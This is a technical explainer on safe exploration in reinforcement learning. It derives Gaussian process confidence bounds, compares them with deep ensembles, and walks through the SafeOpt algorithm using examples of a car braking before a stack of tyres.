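# Gaussian process confidence bounds and deep ensembles in safe exploration

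## Safe exploration and the need for an error bar

Safe exploration is learning by trial while respecting a safety constraint throughout the learning process. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of it. Ordinary reinforcement learning places no safety limits on the actions tried during learning. This is acceptable for a program learning a video game, which can lose ten thousand times without causing harm. But a robot learning on real hardware, or a program that adjusts a patient's treatment, has to rule out harmful actions before trying them. To do so, it needs a prediction of each action's effect and an error bar that bounds how far off the prediction could be.

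Two techniques for producing such error bars are common in the field. A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions that gives a prediction and a standard deviation at every input, and theorems bound how far the true function can lie from that prediction. A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks whose disagreement serves as the error bar. Ensembles can handle far larger problems than GPs, but no comparable theorem exists for them.

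### A car and a stack of tyres

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work with a car that must learn to reach a goal while avoiding a stack of tyres. Call the car's state at time t xₜ: its position, heading and speed. Its action uₜ is a steering angle and a throttle setting. The next state follows from these by a rule known as the dynamics:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ) + wₜ

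Here f is a fixed function that the car does not know, and wₜ is noise, the part of the motion that differs from run to run even when state and action are the same. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state. Engineers usually know something about f in advance. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) write f as the sum of a known physics model and an unknown error. Learning then means estimating the error from recorded motion.

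The simplest way to estimate it is to try actions at random and watch what happens. Close to the tyres, this ends in a crash. The car has to learn which actions cause crashes without crashing, so it must infer the danger from drives that went well.

A smaller version of the problem shows what that inference requires. Suppose the car drives straight at the tyres and brakes at a fixed line, so it chooses only its approach speed, and let f(x) be the gap in metres left after it stops from speed x. At 2 m/s the gap was 1.5 metres. That measurement alone can't show whether 2.1 m/s is safe, because however many speeds the car has tried, some function passes through every measured gap and drops below zero in between. But if we assume that the gap changes by at most 3 metres for each extra metre per second, the car must have at least 1.2 metres to spare at 2.1 m/s, and it won't collide at any speed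 up to 2.5 m/s. Mathematicians call a function with such a limit on its slope Lipschitz continuous.

Safe exploration requires some assumption of this kind. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that a slight change of policy can drastically change the behaviour of a discontinuous system, and *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) calls safe exploration without assumptions an ill-posed problem. GP methods usually make a stronger assumption than a limit on slope, namely a bound on the size and roughness of f relative to a chosen kernel.

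Smoothness only extends one safe speed to its neighbours, so the car still needs a first speed that is known to be safe. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) makes this point for a system with just two unknown numbers in its dynamics, where no first action is safe for every value those numbers could take. The methods therefore all start with something already known to be safe. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024), it is a set S₀ of safe inputs. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume an initial policy that stabilises the system within a small set of states, and As and colleagues assume a non-empty set of safe policies, which a simulator or recorded demonstrations might provide.

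Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, assume the learner can fall back on a cautious policy, called a policy prior. This policy must satisfy the safety constraint under every model of the dynamics that is plausible before learning starts. The vaguer the prior knowledge, the more models the policy must be safe under, and if the knowledge is too vague, no such policy exists.

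### Lack of data and randomness

The car's prediction can be wrong for two reasons. The car may never have driven at 4 m/s, so the prediction is uncertain because data is lacking. This is called epistemic uncertainty. Or the car may have braked from 2 m/s many times and stopped at a slightly different place each time. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more driving can measure it but not remove it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) makes the same distinction for learned dynamics, and adds that epistemic uncertainty should vanish in the limit of infinite data. Safe exploration depends mostly on epistemic uncertainty, which indicates both where to avoid for now and where a measurement would be useful.

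*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is unambiguous only relative to a chosen model. For example, a bump in the track is random noise in a model that omits the car's position, but a learnable feature of f in a model that includes it.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an example that bears more directly on a cautious learner. It has two inputs, 0 and 1, and a hidden coin. Measurements at input 0 are coin flips unrelated to the hidden coin, while a measurement at input 1 reveals it. A million measurements at input 0 leave the uncertainty about input 1 unchanged, but one measurement at input 1 removes it. Young is not writing about safe exploration, but a learner that may sample only where it is already safe faces the same problem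 unless something connects the safe region to what lies outside it. The smoothness assumption provides that connection, so it is very important that the assumption is correct.

### Two ways to compute an error bar

A GP expresses smoothness through its kernel k(x, x′), a function that gives the strength of the relation between the values at x and x′. Suppose the learner has measured y₁, …, yₜ at inputs x₁, …, xₜ. Let yₜ in the formulas below stand for the whole list of measurements, Kₜ for the table of kernel values between every pair of measured inputs, kₜ(x) for the list of kernel values between a new input x and each measured one, I for the identity matrix, and λ for the noise variance that the modeller enters. If the GP predicts zero everywhere before seeing data, its prediction and variance afterwards are

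μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ yₜ

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ kₜ(x)

The prediction μₜ(x) is a weighted sum of the measurements. The weights depend on how closely each measured input relates to x, and the inverse matrix corrects for noise and for measurements that largely repeat one another. The variance σₜ²(x) is k(x, x), its value before any data, minus the second term, which is the reduction due to the measurements.

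The error bar is narrow near the data and widens with distance. For example, with one measurement, k(x, x) = 1 and λ = 0.01, the standard deviation σₜ at the measured input falls from 1 to about 0.1. At an input whose kernel value with the measured one is 0.9, it falls only to about 0.45. Where the kernel value is zero, the standard deviation stays at 1 and the prediction stays at zero.

This σₜ is epistemic, meaning that it measures uncertainty about f itself and excludes the noise in the next reading. Its formula does not contain y, so a reading far from the prediction shifts the prediction but does not widen the error bar. If the kernel is too smooth, surprising data will not widen the bar unless the modeller changes the kernel or λ. For a full car model, Vignola and colleagues fit one GP to each coordinate of the state.

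Deep ensembles instead estimate uncertainty with several neural networks. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train five networks by default, on the same data but from different random starting weights, and each network outputs both a prediction and a variance. Chua and colleagues use a close variant to model dynamics, treating the variances the networks output as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement between networks as epistemic uncertainty.

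### What a well-calibrated model must satisfy

Having a σₜ is not yet having a guarantee. The safety proofs in this field rest on a condition that Fiedler and colleagues state for an input set D roughly as follows:

P[ |f(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ βₜ σₜ(x) for all x in D and all t ≥ 1 ] ≥ 1 − δ

A model that meets this condition is well-calibrated. The confidence multiplier βₜ sets how many standard deviations the error bar extends on each side, and the confidence band is the region between μₜ − βₜσₜ and μₜ + βₜσₜ. Wendl and colleagues state the same condition in terms of models. They call the functions that fit inside the band plausible, and require the true f to be among them in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ.

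Because "for all" is inside the probability, the condition is much stronger than an ordinary 95% interval. If 100 candidate speeds each had their own 95% interval and the errors were independent, the chance that all 100 intervals contain the truth would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Neighbouring speeds have related errors, so the actual probability may be much higher, but the pointwise intervals alone give no useful lower bound on it. The learner also searches for speeds that appear safe and promising, and a speed whose interval is too high appears to be both. The risk accumulates over time, because the band changes with every measurement and each new band is another chance to be wrong.

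The probability is over the data. The car and f are fixed, but the noise varies, and therefore so do the inputs the learner chooses. If the same car repeated its training many times with fresh noise, the band would contain f at every input, throughout training, in at least a fraction 1 − δ of the repetitions.

A GP's 95% interval is Bayesian, meaning that its coverage is averaged over all the functions in the GP's distribution, so it can hold on average and still fail badly for the one car at hand. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) concludes that control with safety guarantees needs frequentist bounds, which hold for a fixed true function f. A survey of predictive control, *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), agrees for cases where the guarantee must be robust. It also describes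 Bayesian bounds that hold uniformly, so a bound can cover every input at once without guaranteeing coverage for a fixed f.

"Well-calibrated" also has a weaker everyday sense. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use it for forecasts that match long-run frequencies, so that 90% intervals contain about 90% of outcomes. A model can meet that standard even if all its misses are in the strip of track beside the tyres.

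Berkenkamp and colleagues note that if safety is the only goal, any model that meets the strong condition is sufficient, even if it is not a GP. Their safety argument therefore applies to neural networks only to the extent that someone can show that a network's band meets the condition.

### Three meanings of "safe"

The band limits what f can be. The definition of harm then determines what the learner has to check. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven constraint formulations. GP and ensemble methods mostly define harm by a threshold, a region or a budget.

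Under the threshold notion, every setting the learner tests must have a value of at least h, or f(xₜ) ≥ h for all t. The braking example fits this notion, with h = 0. Fiedler and colleagues mention treatment settings that must keep a patient's comfort above a minimum. The learner has no dynamics to track and can certify a setting by checking that the bottom of the band, μₜ − βₜσₜ, lies above h.

The region notion concerns motion over time. A harmless present state is not enough, because a car can be well clear of the tyres and already moving too fast to stop. Berkenkamp and colleagues require the state never to leave the region of attraction, a set of states from which the policy keeps the system inside the set for ever and eventually brings it to its goal. Their system has no process noise, which matters because Gaussian noise has no upper limit and, given enough time, will push the state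 out of any bounded region.

For noisy systems, the safety constraint is more often a limit on expected total cost. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), each step has a cost, such as 1 for each collision, and the expected total over an episode must not exceed d. In safe exploration, every policy that the learner runs must meet this limit, including the early ones.

A limit on expected total damage constrains only the average, so single trajectories can be much worse. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example in which going left earns one unit of reward and one of damage, while going right ends the episode. With an expected-damage budget of 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Its damage averages 5 but reaches 10 or more in about one episode in six. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five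 times and then right. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that cumulative constraints can likewise allow isolated unsafe actions, and proposes turning the remaining budget into a limit on each action.

A tight budget does give some protection against the single bad run. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the chance of entering an unsafe state at all is no greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step and no discounting, a budget of d = 0.05 therefore caps the chance of any collision at 5% per episode. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise find that a suitable cost can imply a limit on probability, though the two constraints are not equivalent. A policy that hits the tyres in only 1% of episodes,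 but then scrapes along them for ten steps, has an expected cost of 0.1 and exceeds the budget. Even a policy that stays at the limit has an expected fifty unsafe steps over a thousand episodes.

Theorems about budgets add a second probability on top of this average, and Vignola and colleagues keep the two separate. They guarantee that the expected cost of every policy the car runs stays within d, with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of learning and of the models the algorithm samples. With δ = 0.005, there is at least a 99% chance that every policy's expected cost is within d, but the car may still hit the tyres on any particular drive.

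## How the Gaussian process confidence bound is derived

A GP is well-calibrated only if its multiplier βₜ is large enough. Theorems give a sufficient value if f belongs to the function space that the kernel defines, the norm of f in that space is at most a known number B, and the measurement noise has light tails. This value is the sum of B, which accounts for what the data do not determine about f, and a second term, which accounts for the noise.

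### The function space of a kernel

Fix an input x₁ and let x vary. For common kernels, k(x, x₁) is then a bump centred on x₁, and adding up weighted bumps gives more complicated functions:

f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + α_N k(x, x_N)

The squared norm of such a function is

‖f‖² = Σₙ Σₘ αₙ αₘ k(xₙ, xₘ)

The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of k contains all these sums and the limits of sequences of them that converge in this norm.

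The RKHS norm measures both size and roughness. For example, if two approach speeds have a kernel value of 0.9, and k(x, x) = 1, the smallest norm of a function equal to 1 at both speeds is about 1.03. The smallest norm is about 4.5 if the function equals 1 at one speed and −1 at the other, because it then needs a tall bump at each speed, with weights 10 and −10, that nearly cancel. If the speeds are closer, with a kernel value of 0.99, the smallest norm for these opposite values rises to about 14.

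The proofs use one fact about this space, the reproducing property: the value f(x) equals the inner product of f with the bump at x, written ⟨f, k(x, ·)⟩. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is never larger than the product of the two norms. Therefore

|f(x)| ≤ B √k(x, x)

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ B √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′))

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, use the second inequality to explain why the norm measures smoothness. For the two speeds with kernel value 0.9, this inequality limits the difference between the gaps to 0.45B. The first inequality gives an error bar before any data arrive. Vignola and colleagues use this error bar to constrain their initial policy, which must be safe under every dynamics function that differs from the prior model by at most B√k(x, x) in each coordinate.

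### Exact measurements

With noiseless data and λ = 0, the same inequality yields the whole bound. The GP's prediction is then μₜ(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ f(xᵢ), with weights a = Kₜ⁻¹kₜ(x). Each f(xᵢ) is itself an inner product, so the error is

f(x) − μₜ(x) = ⟨f, k(x, ·) − Σᵢ aᵢ k(xᵢ, ·)⟩

The function on the right of the comma is the part of the bump at x that the bumps at the measured inputs cannot reproduce. Its squared norm works out to k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀKₜ⁻¹kₜ(x), which is exactly σₜ²(x). Cauchy–Schwarz then gives

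|f(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ B σₜ(x)

This statement involves no probability. In the GP formula σₜ(x) is a standard deviation, but it is also the largest error that any function of norm 1 could produce at x. For λ > 0 the weights become a = (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹kₜ(x) and the squared norm becomes σₜ²(x) − λ‖a‖², which is slightly smaller than σₜ²(x), so the inequality still holds.

### Noise in data the learner chose

Real readings are yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ, and the noise adds Σᵢ aᵢεᵢ to the prediction. The theorems assume that the noise is R-sub-Gaussian, which means that, given everything before it, each εᵢ has mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Mean-zero noise that stays between −R and R meets this condition.

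If the learner fixes all its inputs in advance, the weights are fixed numbers and much of the noise cancels. At any single x, the noise term exceeds (R/√λ) σₜ(x) √(2 ln(2/δ)) with probability at most δ. For δ = 0.01 and R = √λ, this threshold is about 3.3 standard deviations.

A safe learner chooses its inputs based on earlier readings, which can bias its averages even when the noise in each reading has mean zero. Suppose each reading of the gap is 0.1 metres too high or too low with equal chance. The car tests a speed once, repeats the test only if the first reading was low, and averages its readings. The average is 0.1 metres too high half the time, correct a quarter of the time, and 0.1 metres too low a quarter of the time. The expected error is therefore +0.025 metres, which makes the speed look safer than it is.

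The proof deals with this in two steps. The first applies Cauchy–Schwarz again, to separate the input x from the noise:

|Σᵢ aᵢεᵢ| ≤ (σₜ(x)/√λ) √Nₜ, where Nₜ = εᵀKₜ(Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ε

Because Nₜ does not depend on x, a bound on Nₜ covers every input at once, even if there are infinitely many. Mathematicians call such a bound self-normalised concentration, because the matrix that scales the noise comes from inputs whose choice depended partly on earlier noise.

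The second step limits Nₜ at all times, and it works like an argument about a betting game. Choose a function g before any data arrive, and let the gambler's capital after t measurements be

Mₜ = exp( Σᵢ εᵢg(xᵢ) − (R²/2) Σᵢ g(xᵢ)² )

The capital starts at 1. When the learner picks xₜ, it may use every earlier reading, but the noise εₜ is still to come. The stake g(xₜ) is therefore settled before the outcome, and the sub-Gaussian assumption ensures that the expected capital never rises. A process with this property is called a supermartingale. Averaging over functions g drawn from a GP with a rescaled kernel preserves the property, and the average has a closed form:

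M̄ₜ = det(I + Kₜ/λ)^(−1/2) exp(Nₜ/(2R²))

A supermartingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative has a probability of at most δ of ever exceeding 1/δ. Chowdhury and Gopalan prove this step by stopping the game at the first moment the limit fails. The word "ever" is what makes the result hold at all times, with no separate allowance for each new measurement. Solving M̄ₜ ≤ 1/δ for Nₜ gives

Nₜ ≤ R² ( ln det(I + Kₜ/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

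Adding the noise term to Bσₜ(x) then gives |f(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ βₜσₜ(x) for all x and t, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

βₜ = B + (R/√λ) √( ln det(I + Kₜ/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

### Three versions of the multiplier

The first bound of this kind was much looser. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, proved that a GP is well-calibrated with

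βₜ = √( 2B² + 300 γₜ ln³(t/δ) )

Here γₜ is the information gain, the largest value of ½ ln det(I + Kₜ/λ) over all choices of t inputs. Their proof is by induction, controlling the noise at each step on the assumption that the band has held so far. It requires bounded noise. With B = 10, γₜ = 20, t = 100 and δ = 0.01, the multiplier is about 2,165. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) calls the bound quite loose.

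Chowdhury and Gopalan replaced the induction with the supermartingale argument and obtained

βₜ = B + R √( 2(γₜ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) )

This removed the factor of 300 and the cubed logarithm, and extended the result to sub-Gaussian noise. It became the standard bound for analyzing safe exploration. Vignola and colleagues apply it to learned dynamics with m state coordinates by replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(m/δ). For a car with four coordinates and δ = 0.01, this raises the logarithm only from 4.6 to 6.0.

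The theorem fixes λ at 1 + 2/T, where T is the planned number of measurements, however small the real noise is. If k(x, x) = 1, one measurement then reduces the standard deviation at its own input from 1 to only about 0.7, compared with 0.1 for λ = 0.01. A bound with a smaller multiplier can therefore still give a wider band. *Streaming kernel regression* lets the modeller choose λ freely.

γₜ is also hard to compute. Srinivas and colleagues note that finding the most informative set of inputs is NP-hard, so in practice users have to substitute an upper bound for the exact value in large problems. In 2021, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe replaced γₜ with a determinant computed from the inputs the learner actually measured. Fiedler and colleagues later pointed out that a slightly better result follows from Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis, which predates Chowdhury and Gopalan's paper. That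 result is the formula derived above, with ln det(I + Kₜ/λ) and a free λ. Every quantity in it except B and R comes from the data and the modeller's settings. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) builds a safe learning algorithm on the same result.

### A worked example

Let B = 10, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, and suppose the log-determinant has reached 40, an illustrative value. Then R/√λ = 1 and 2 ln(1/δ) = 9.2, so

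β = 10 + √(40 + 9.2) ≈ 17.0

B makes up 59% of this. Changing one number at a time shows what the multiplier is sensitive to:

| Change | β |
|---|---|
| None | 17.0 |
| δ = 0.0001 instead of 0.01 | 17.6 |
| Log-determinant 80 instead of 40 | 19.4 |
| R = 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 24.0 |
| B = 20 instead of 10 | 27.0 |

Making the failure probability a hundred times smaller barely increases βₜ, while doubling B adds 10 to it. More data never reduce the B term, so the band narrows only because σₜ(x) falls faster than βₜ rises.

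The braking car from before shows how cautious this bound is. After its single test at 2 m/s, which left a gap of 1.5 metres, the log-determinant is ln 101 ≈ 4.6 and β is 13.7. At 2 m/s the GP predicts 1.49 metres with an error bar of 1.37 metres, so the car can barely certify the speed it has tested. At a speed whose kernel value with 2 m/s is 0.9, the band runs from −4.8 to 7.4 metres. Because the bands are so wide and B is hard to know, many programmers use a fixed multiplier such as 2 instead of β, though no theorem justifies it.

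### Information gain and dimension

The log-determinant has a meaning of its own. If f really were a draw from the GP and the noise were normal with variance λ, then ½ ln det(I + Kₜ/λ) would be the information that the readings carry about f. It also equals a sum over the measurements:

½ Σₛ ln(1 + σₛ₋₁²(xₛ)/λ)

Each measurement therefore contributes more when the model's uncertainty at that input was higher just beforehand. With k(x, x) = 1 and λ = 0.01, a first measurement adds 2.3 to half the log-determinant, and an immediate repeat at the same input adds only 0.34. A log-determinant of 40 corresponds to about nine measurements at unrelated inputs, or many more at related ones.

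The growth of γ with the number of measurements T depends on the kernel and the number of input dimensions d. The squared exponential kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2l²)) with length scale l, describes very smooth functions. Srinivas and colleagues show that its information gain grows at most on the order of (ln T)^(d+1). Matérn kernels have a parameter ν that sets the smoothness, with smaller ν giving rougher functions. *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) cites a growth rate for Matérn kernels of T^(d/(2ν+d)), up to logarithmic factors, which improves on the rate that Srinivas and colleagues first proved. With ν = 2.5, the exponent is 0.17 in one dimension, 0.44 in four and 0.8 in twenty. An exponent near 1 means that later measurements can add almost as much information as earlier ones.

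The squared exponential kernel's logarithmic rate, (ln T)^(d+1), grows exponentially with the dimension d. For T = 1,000, it is about 48 in one dimension and about 109,000 in five. These figures leave out constants, but with λ = 0.01 a thousand measurements can never yield an information gain above about 2,300. In five dimensions, the rate is therefore not useful until T is very large.

The number of input dimensions also affects whether the theory guarantees that the band shrinks. Chowdhury and Gopalan show that the standard deviations at the chosen inputs, each taken just before its measurement, sum to at most √(4(T + 2)γ_T). Since β grows like √γ, the average error bar at those inputs is at most of order γ_T/√T. This average is guaranteed to shrink only if γ grows more slowly than √T, which for a Matérn kernel means d < 2ν. With ν = 2.5, the condition holds for up to four input dimensions.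 Vignola and colleagues' proof that learning finishes in finite time requires γ³ to grow more slowly than T, which for a Matérn kernel means d < ν. A car with four state coordinates and two controls has six inputs, so ν would have to exceed 6. The band remains valid in higher dimensions, but it may stay too wide to certify anything new.

One remedy is to let λ grow with the planned number of measurements. Hu and Simchi-Levi report that *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) obtains better guarantees for Matérn kernels this way. Those guarantees concern regret, the total reward a learner loses by not knowing the best input from the start.

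### How much narrower the band could be

For inputs fixed in advance, suitable kernels allow multipliers that grow only logarithmically with the number of measurements. In November 2026, Hu and Simchi-Levi proved that this is not possible in general for inputs chosen along the way, answering a question researchers had asked since 2021. They add a linear kernel in one coordinate to a periodic kernel in another, and let the learner choose the first coordinate based on past noise so that the errors all push the estimated slope in the same direction. With probability at least 6/11, the error at a point fixed in advance is then of order B + (R/√λ)√γ standard deviations. A multiplier that works for every kernel and every way of choosing inputs must therefore include the √γ term. It is still unknown whether a smaller multiplier is possible for a squared exponential or Matérn kernel alone, or for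 a safe learner, which does not choose its inputs to make the errors add up.

There is more room to improve the constant factors. Far from all data, the weights aᵢ are close to zero, so noise can hardly affect the prediction. The second Cauchy–Schwarz step nevertheless allows for noise in proportion to σₜ(x), which is largest there. In the worked example, the band at an unexplored input is ±17, although the norm bound alone limits |f(x)| to 10. A learner can therefore cut the band off at ±10 without weakening the guarantee.

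Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, remove this waste by giving noise a separate term that depends on the weights. They compared total band size over up to 1,000 randomly placed measurements in one, two and three dimensions. Their band was smaller than Abbasi-Yadkori's in every setting, and the advantage grew with dimension. Their proof treats the inputs as fixed, so it does not directly cover a learner that chooses its next test based on earlier, noisy results.

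In *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression*, Flynn (2024) keeps the sequential setting and derives new bounds from supermartingale-type inequalities. Flynn proves that these bounds are always tighter than the earlier ones for this setting, and computes them efficiently by solving an optimisation problem. Flynn's improvement is the more useful one for safe exploration, though it is less simple than a formula for β.

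Another option is to assume a hard limit on the noise. *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (2025) derives the tightest possible bound when the total energy of the noise is limited, and *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) derives a tight bound for functions with several outputs. These bounds still require B, but they hold for every noise sequence within the limit, so it doesn't matter how the learner chose its inputs. They must therefore also cover noise that doesn't cancel out, and Teutsch and colleagues consider deterministic bounds of this type overly conservative.

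### If the function is drawn from the prior

In everything above, f is one fixed function and the GP is only a device for computing μₜ and σₜ. The Bayesian reading takes the GP literally and assumes that nature drew f from it. The proof then becomes much shorter. Given the readings so far, f(x) has a normal distribution with mean μₜ(x) and standard deviation σₜ(x), whatever rule the learner used to choose its inputs, because that rule used nothing beyond those readings. What remains is to add up the failure probabilities over inputs and times. For a finite set of |D| inputs, Srinivas and colleagues obtain

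βₜ = √( 2 ln(|D| t² π²/(6δ)) )

With 100 candidate speeds, t = 100 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 6.2. It contains neither B nor γ. For a continuous range of inputs, Srinivas and colleagues cover the range with an increasingly fine grid and need a further assumption about the slopes of the drawn functions.

The 6.2 and the larger multiplier come from results about different functions, so the first is not a special case of the second. Every function in the RKHS is a weighted sum of basic shapes, and its squared norm is the sum of the squared weights. In a draw from the GP, each weight is an independent standard normal variable. For kernels with infinitely many basic shapes, such as the squared exponential and Matérn kernels, the sum of squares is infinite with probability 1. A function drawn from the prior is therefore too rough for any finite B, and the functions that the fixed-function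 theorem covers have probability zero under the prior.

An engineer who uses the smaller multiplier thus makes a different assumption, that the car's dynamics were drawn from the distribution the kernel describes. A real car's dynamics are not drawn from a Gaussian process. The fixed-function theorem avoids that assumption, but its guarantee for this car is only as reliable as the value chosen for B.

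## SafeOpt: testing only settings certified as safe

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm based on the confidence band, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. SafeOpt looks for the best of a finite set D of settings, such as the gains of a controller or the electrode positions of a spinal implant, by testing them one at a time. Each test of a setting x returns a noisy reading of f(x), and f(x) must not be below a threshold h for any setting tested. SafeOpt is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which is search guided by a probabilistic model, and most safe variants of Bayesian optimisation descend from it.

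In the original algorithm, f is both the reward and the measure of safety. This works for a muscle response that should be strong and must never be too weak, but not for the braking car, because maximising its gap to the tyres would mean hardly moving. *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2021) therefore uses separate functions for the reward and each safety constraint, so that a robot can maximise speed while keeping its distance from an obstacle. The single-function version is enough to explain the method.

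### One round of the algorithm

SafeOpt starts from a seed set S₀ of settings known to be safe, a kernel, a multiplier βₜ and a Lipschitz constant L, the steepest slope that f can have. Each round begins by intersecting the newest confidence band with all earlier ones:

Cₜ(x) = Cₜ₋₁(x) ∩ [μₜ₋₁(x) − βₜσₜ₋₁(x), μₜ₋₁(x) + βₜσₜ₋₁(x)]

Let ℓₜ(x) and uₜ(x) be the lower and upper ends of this interval, and wₜ(x) its width. If every band contains f, so does their intersection. A well-calibrated model's guarantee covers all times at once, so intersecting the bands does not increase the failure probability. Intersecting also ensures that the intervals never widen, so a setting certified once stays certified.

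The algorithm then computes the safe set. A setting x′ belongs to it if some setting x in the previous safe set has a lower bound high enough to cover the distance between them:

Sₜ = { x′ in D : ℓₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x in Sₜ₋₁ }

For example, suppose h = 0, L = 2, and the learner has tested setting 0 and found a lower bound of 0.6 there. As in the braking example, the slope limit then certifies every setting within 0.6/2 = 0.3 of setting 0. If the available settings are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, the safe set is now 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

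Within this set, only two kinds of setting are worth a test. Possible maximisers are those that could still turn out to be the best:

Mₜ = { x in Sₜ : uₜ(x) ≥ the largest ℓₜ in Sₜ }

Possible expanders are those that could certify something new if their true value were as high as the band allows:

Gₜ = { x in Sₜ : uₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside Sₜ }

Suppose the interval is [0.6, 1.0] at setting 0 and [−0.1, 1.3] at setting 0.3, with intervals of intermediate width at 0.1 and 0.2. Setting 0.3 is a possible maximiser because its upper bound of 1.3 exceeds 0.6. It is also a possible expander because a value of 1.3 there would certify every setting within 0.65 of it. Setting 0.3 can be tested despite its lower bound of −0.1 because the slope limit has already certified it from setting 0.

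The algorithm tests the member of Mₜ or Gₜ with the widest interval, here setting 0.3, and updates the GP with the reading. If the interval there shrinks to [0.4, 0.8], the algorithm uses the lower bound of 0.4 to certify settings up to 0.5 and begins the next round. Whenever the user stops it, the algorithm recommends the certified setting with the highest lower bound.

SafeOpt does no further tests on settings outside both sets. Suppose the safe set later reaches 0.8 and the highest lower bound is 0.9. A setting at 0.1 with an upper bound of 0.8 cannot be the best, and it could certify nothing beyond 0.5, which is already inside the safe set. SafeOpt therefore does not need to reduce the remaining uncertainty about that setting.

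A simpler rule is to test whichever certified setting has the highest upper bound. Sui and colleagues compared this rule with SafeOpt on 100 functions drawn from a GP, with 100 starting points for each. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck at a local optimum, because it gives no priority to poor settings at the edge of the safe set, even when better ones lie beyond them. SafeOpt ended closer to the best reachable value on average.

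### Which settings the learner can reach

No safe learner can be sure of finding the best setting in D. To describe what it can find, Sui and colleagues imagine a learner that knows f to within ε on a set S, and ask what that learner could certify next:

R_ε(S) = S ∪ { x′ in D : f(x) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x in S }

Repeating this step from S₀ eventually adds nothing new. The resulting set, R̄_ε(S₀), is the safely reachable set. The learner's target is the highest value of f within it.

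A safe region cut off from the seed by unsafe settings never enters this set. If x is a safe setting and z an unsafe one, f falls from f(x) to below h between them. Its slope is at most L, so z must be more than (f(x) − h)/L away from x. Even with perfect knowledge of f(x), the learner can use x to certify settings only up to that distance, which never reaches the nearest unsafe setting. With a single parameter, every setting beyond an unsafe stretch is farther away still, so the learner cannot jump across. With two or more parameters, it may find a way round unless unsafe settings surround the region completely.

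Suppose a legged robot is stable when it walks and when it runs, but falls at the speeds in between. If the seed is a walking speed, SafeOpt will find the best walking speed and never try running. More data will not help, because the only informative tests are at the unsafe speeds. The engineer would have to supply a running speed already known to be safe.

The choice of seed therefore determines which optimum the learner can find. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which tunes antennas in telecommunications networks, draws its initial safe set from earlier tuning problems with other antennas. A seed also needs some margin above the threshold h. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) point out in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* that h cannot equal the performance of the initial controller, because the algorithm could then certify nothing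 nearby.

### The two halves of the theorem

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt both tests only safe settings and, after a finite number of tests, recommends a setting whose value is within ε of the best value in R̄_ε(S₀).

The safety half has a short proof. The seeds are safe by assumption. If x is certified and the band contains f, then

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ ℓₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

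for every x′ that x certifies, so each new safe set contains only safe settings. Nothing in this argument depends on how narrow the band is or how the algorithm picks its next test. A learner with a needlessly large βₜ is still safe, though it may never leave its seed set.

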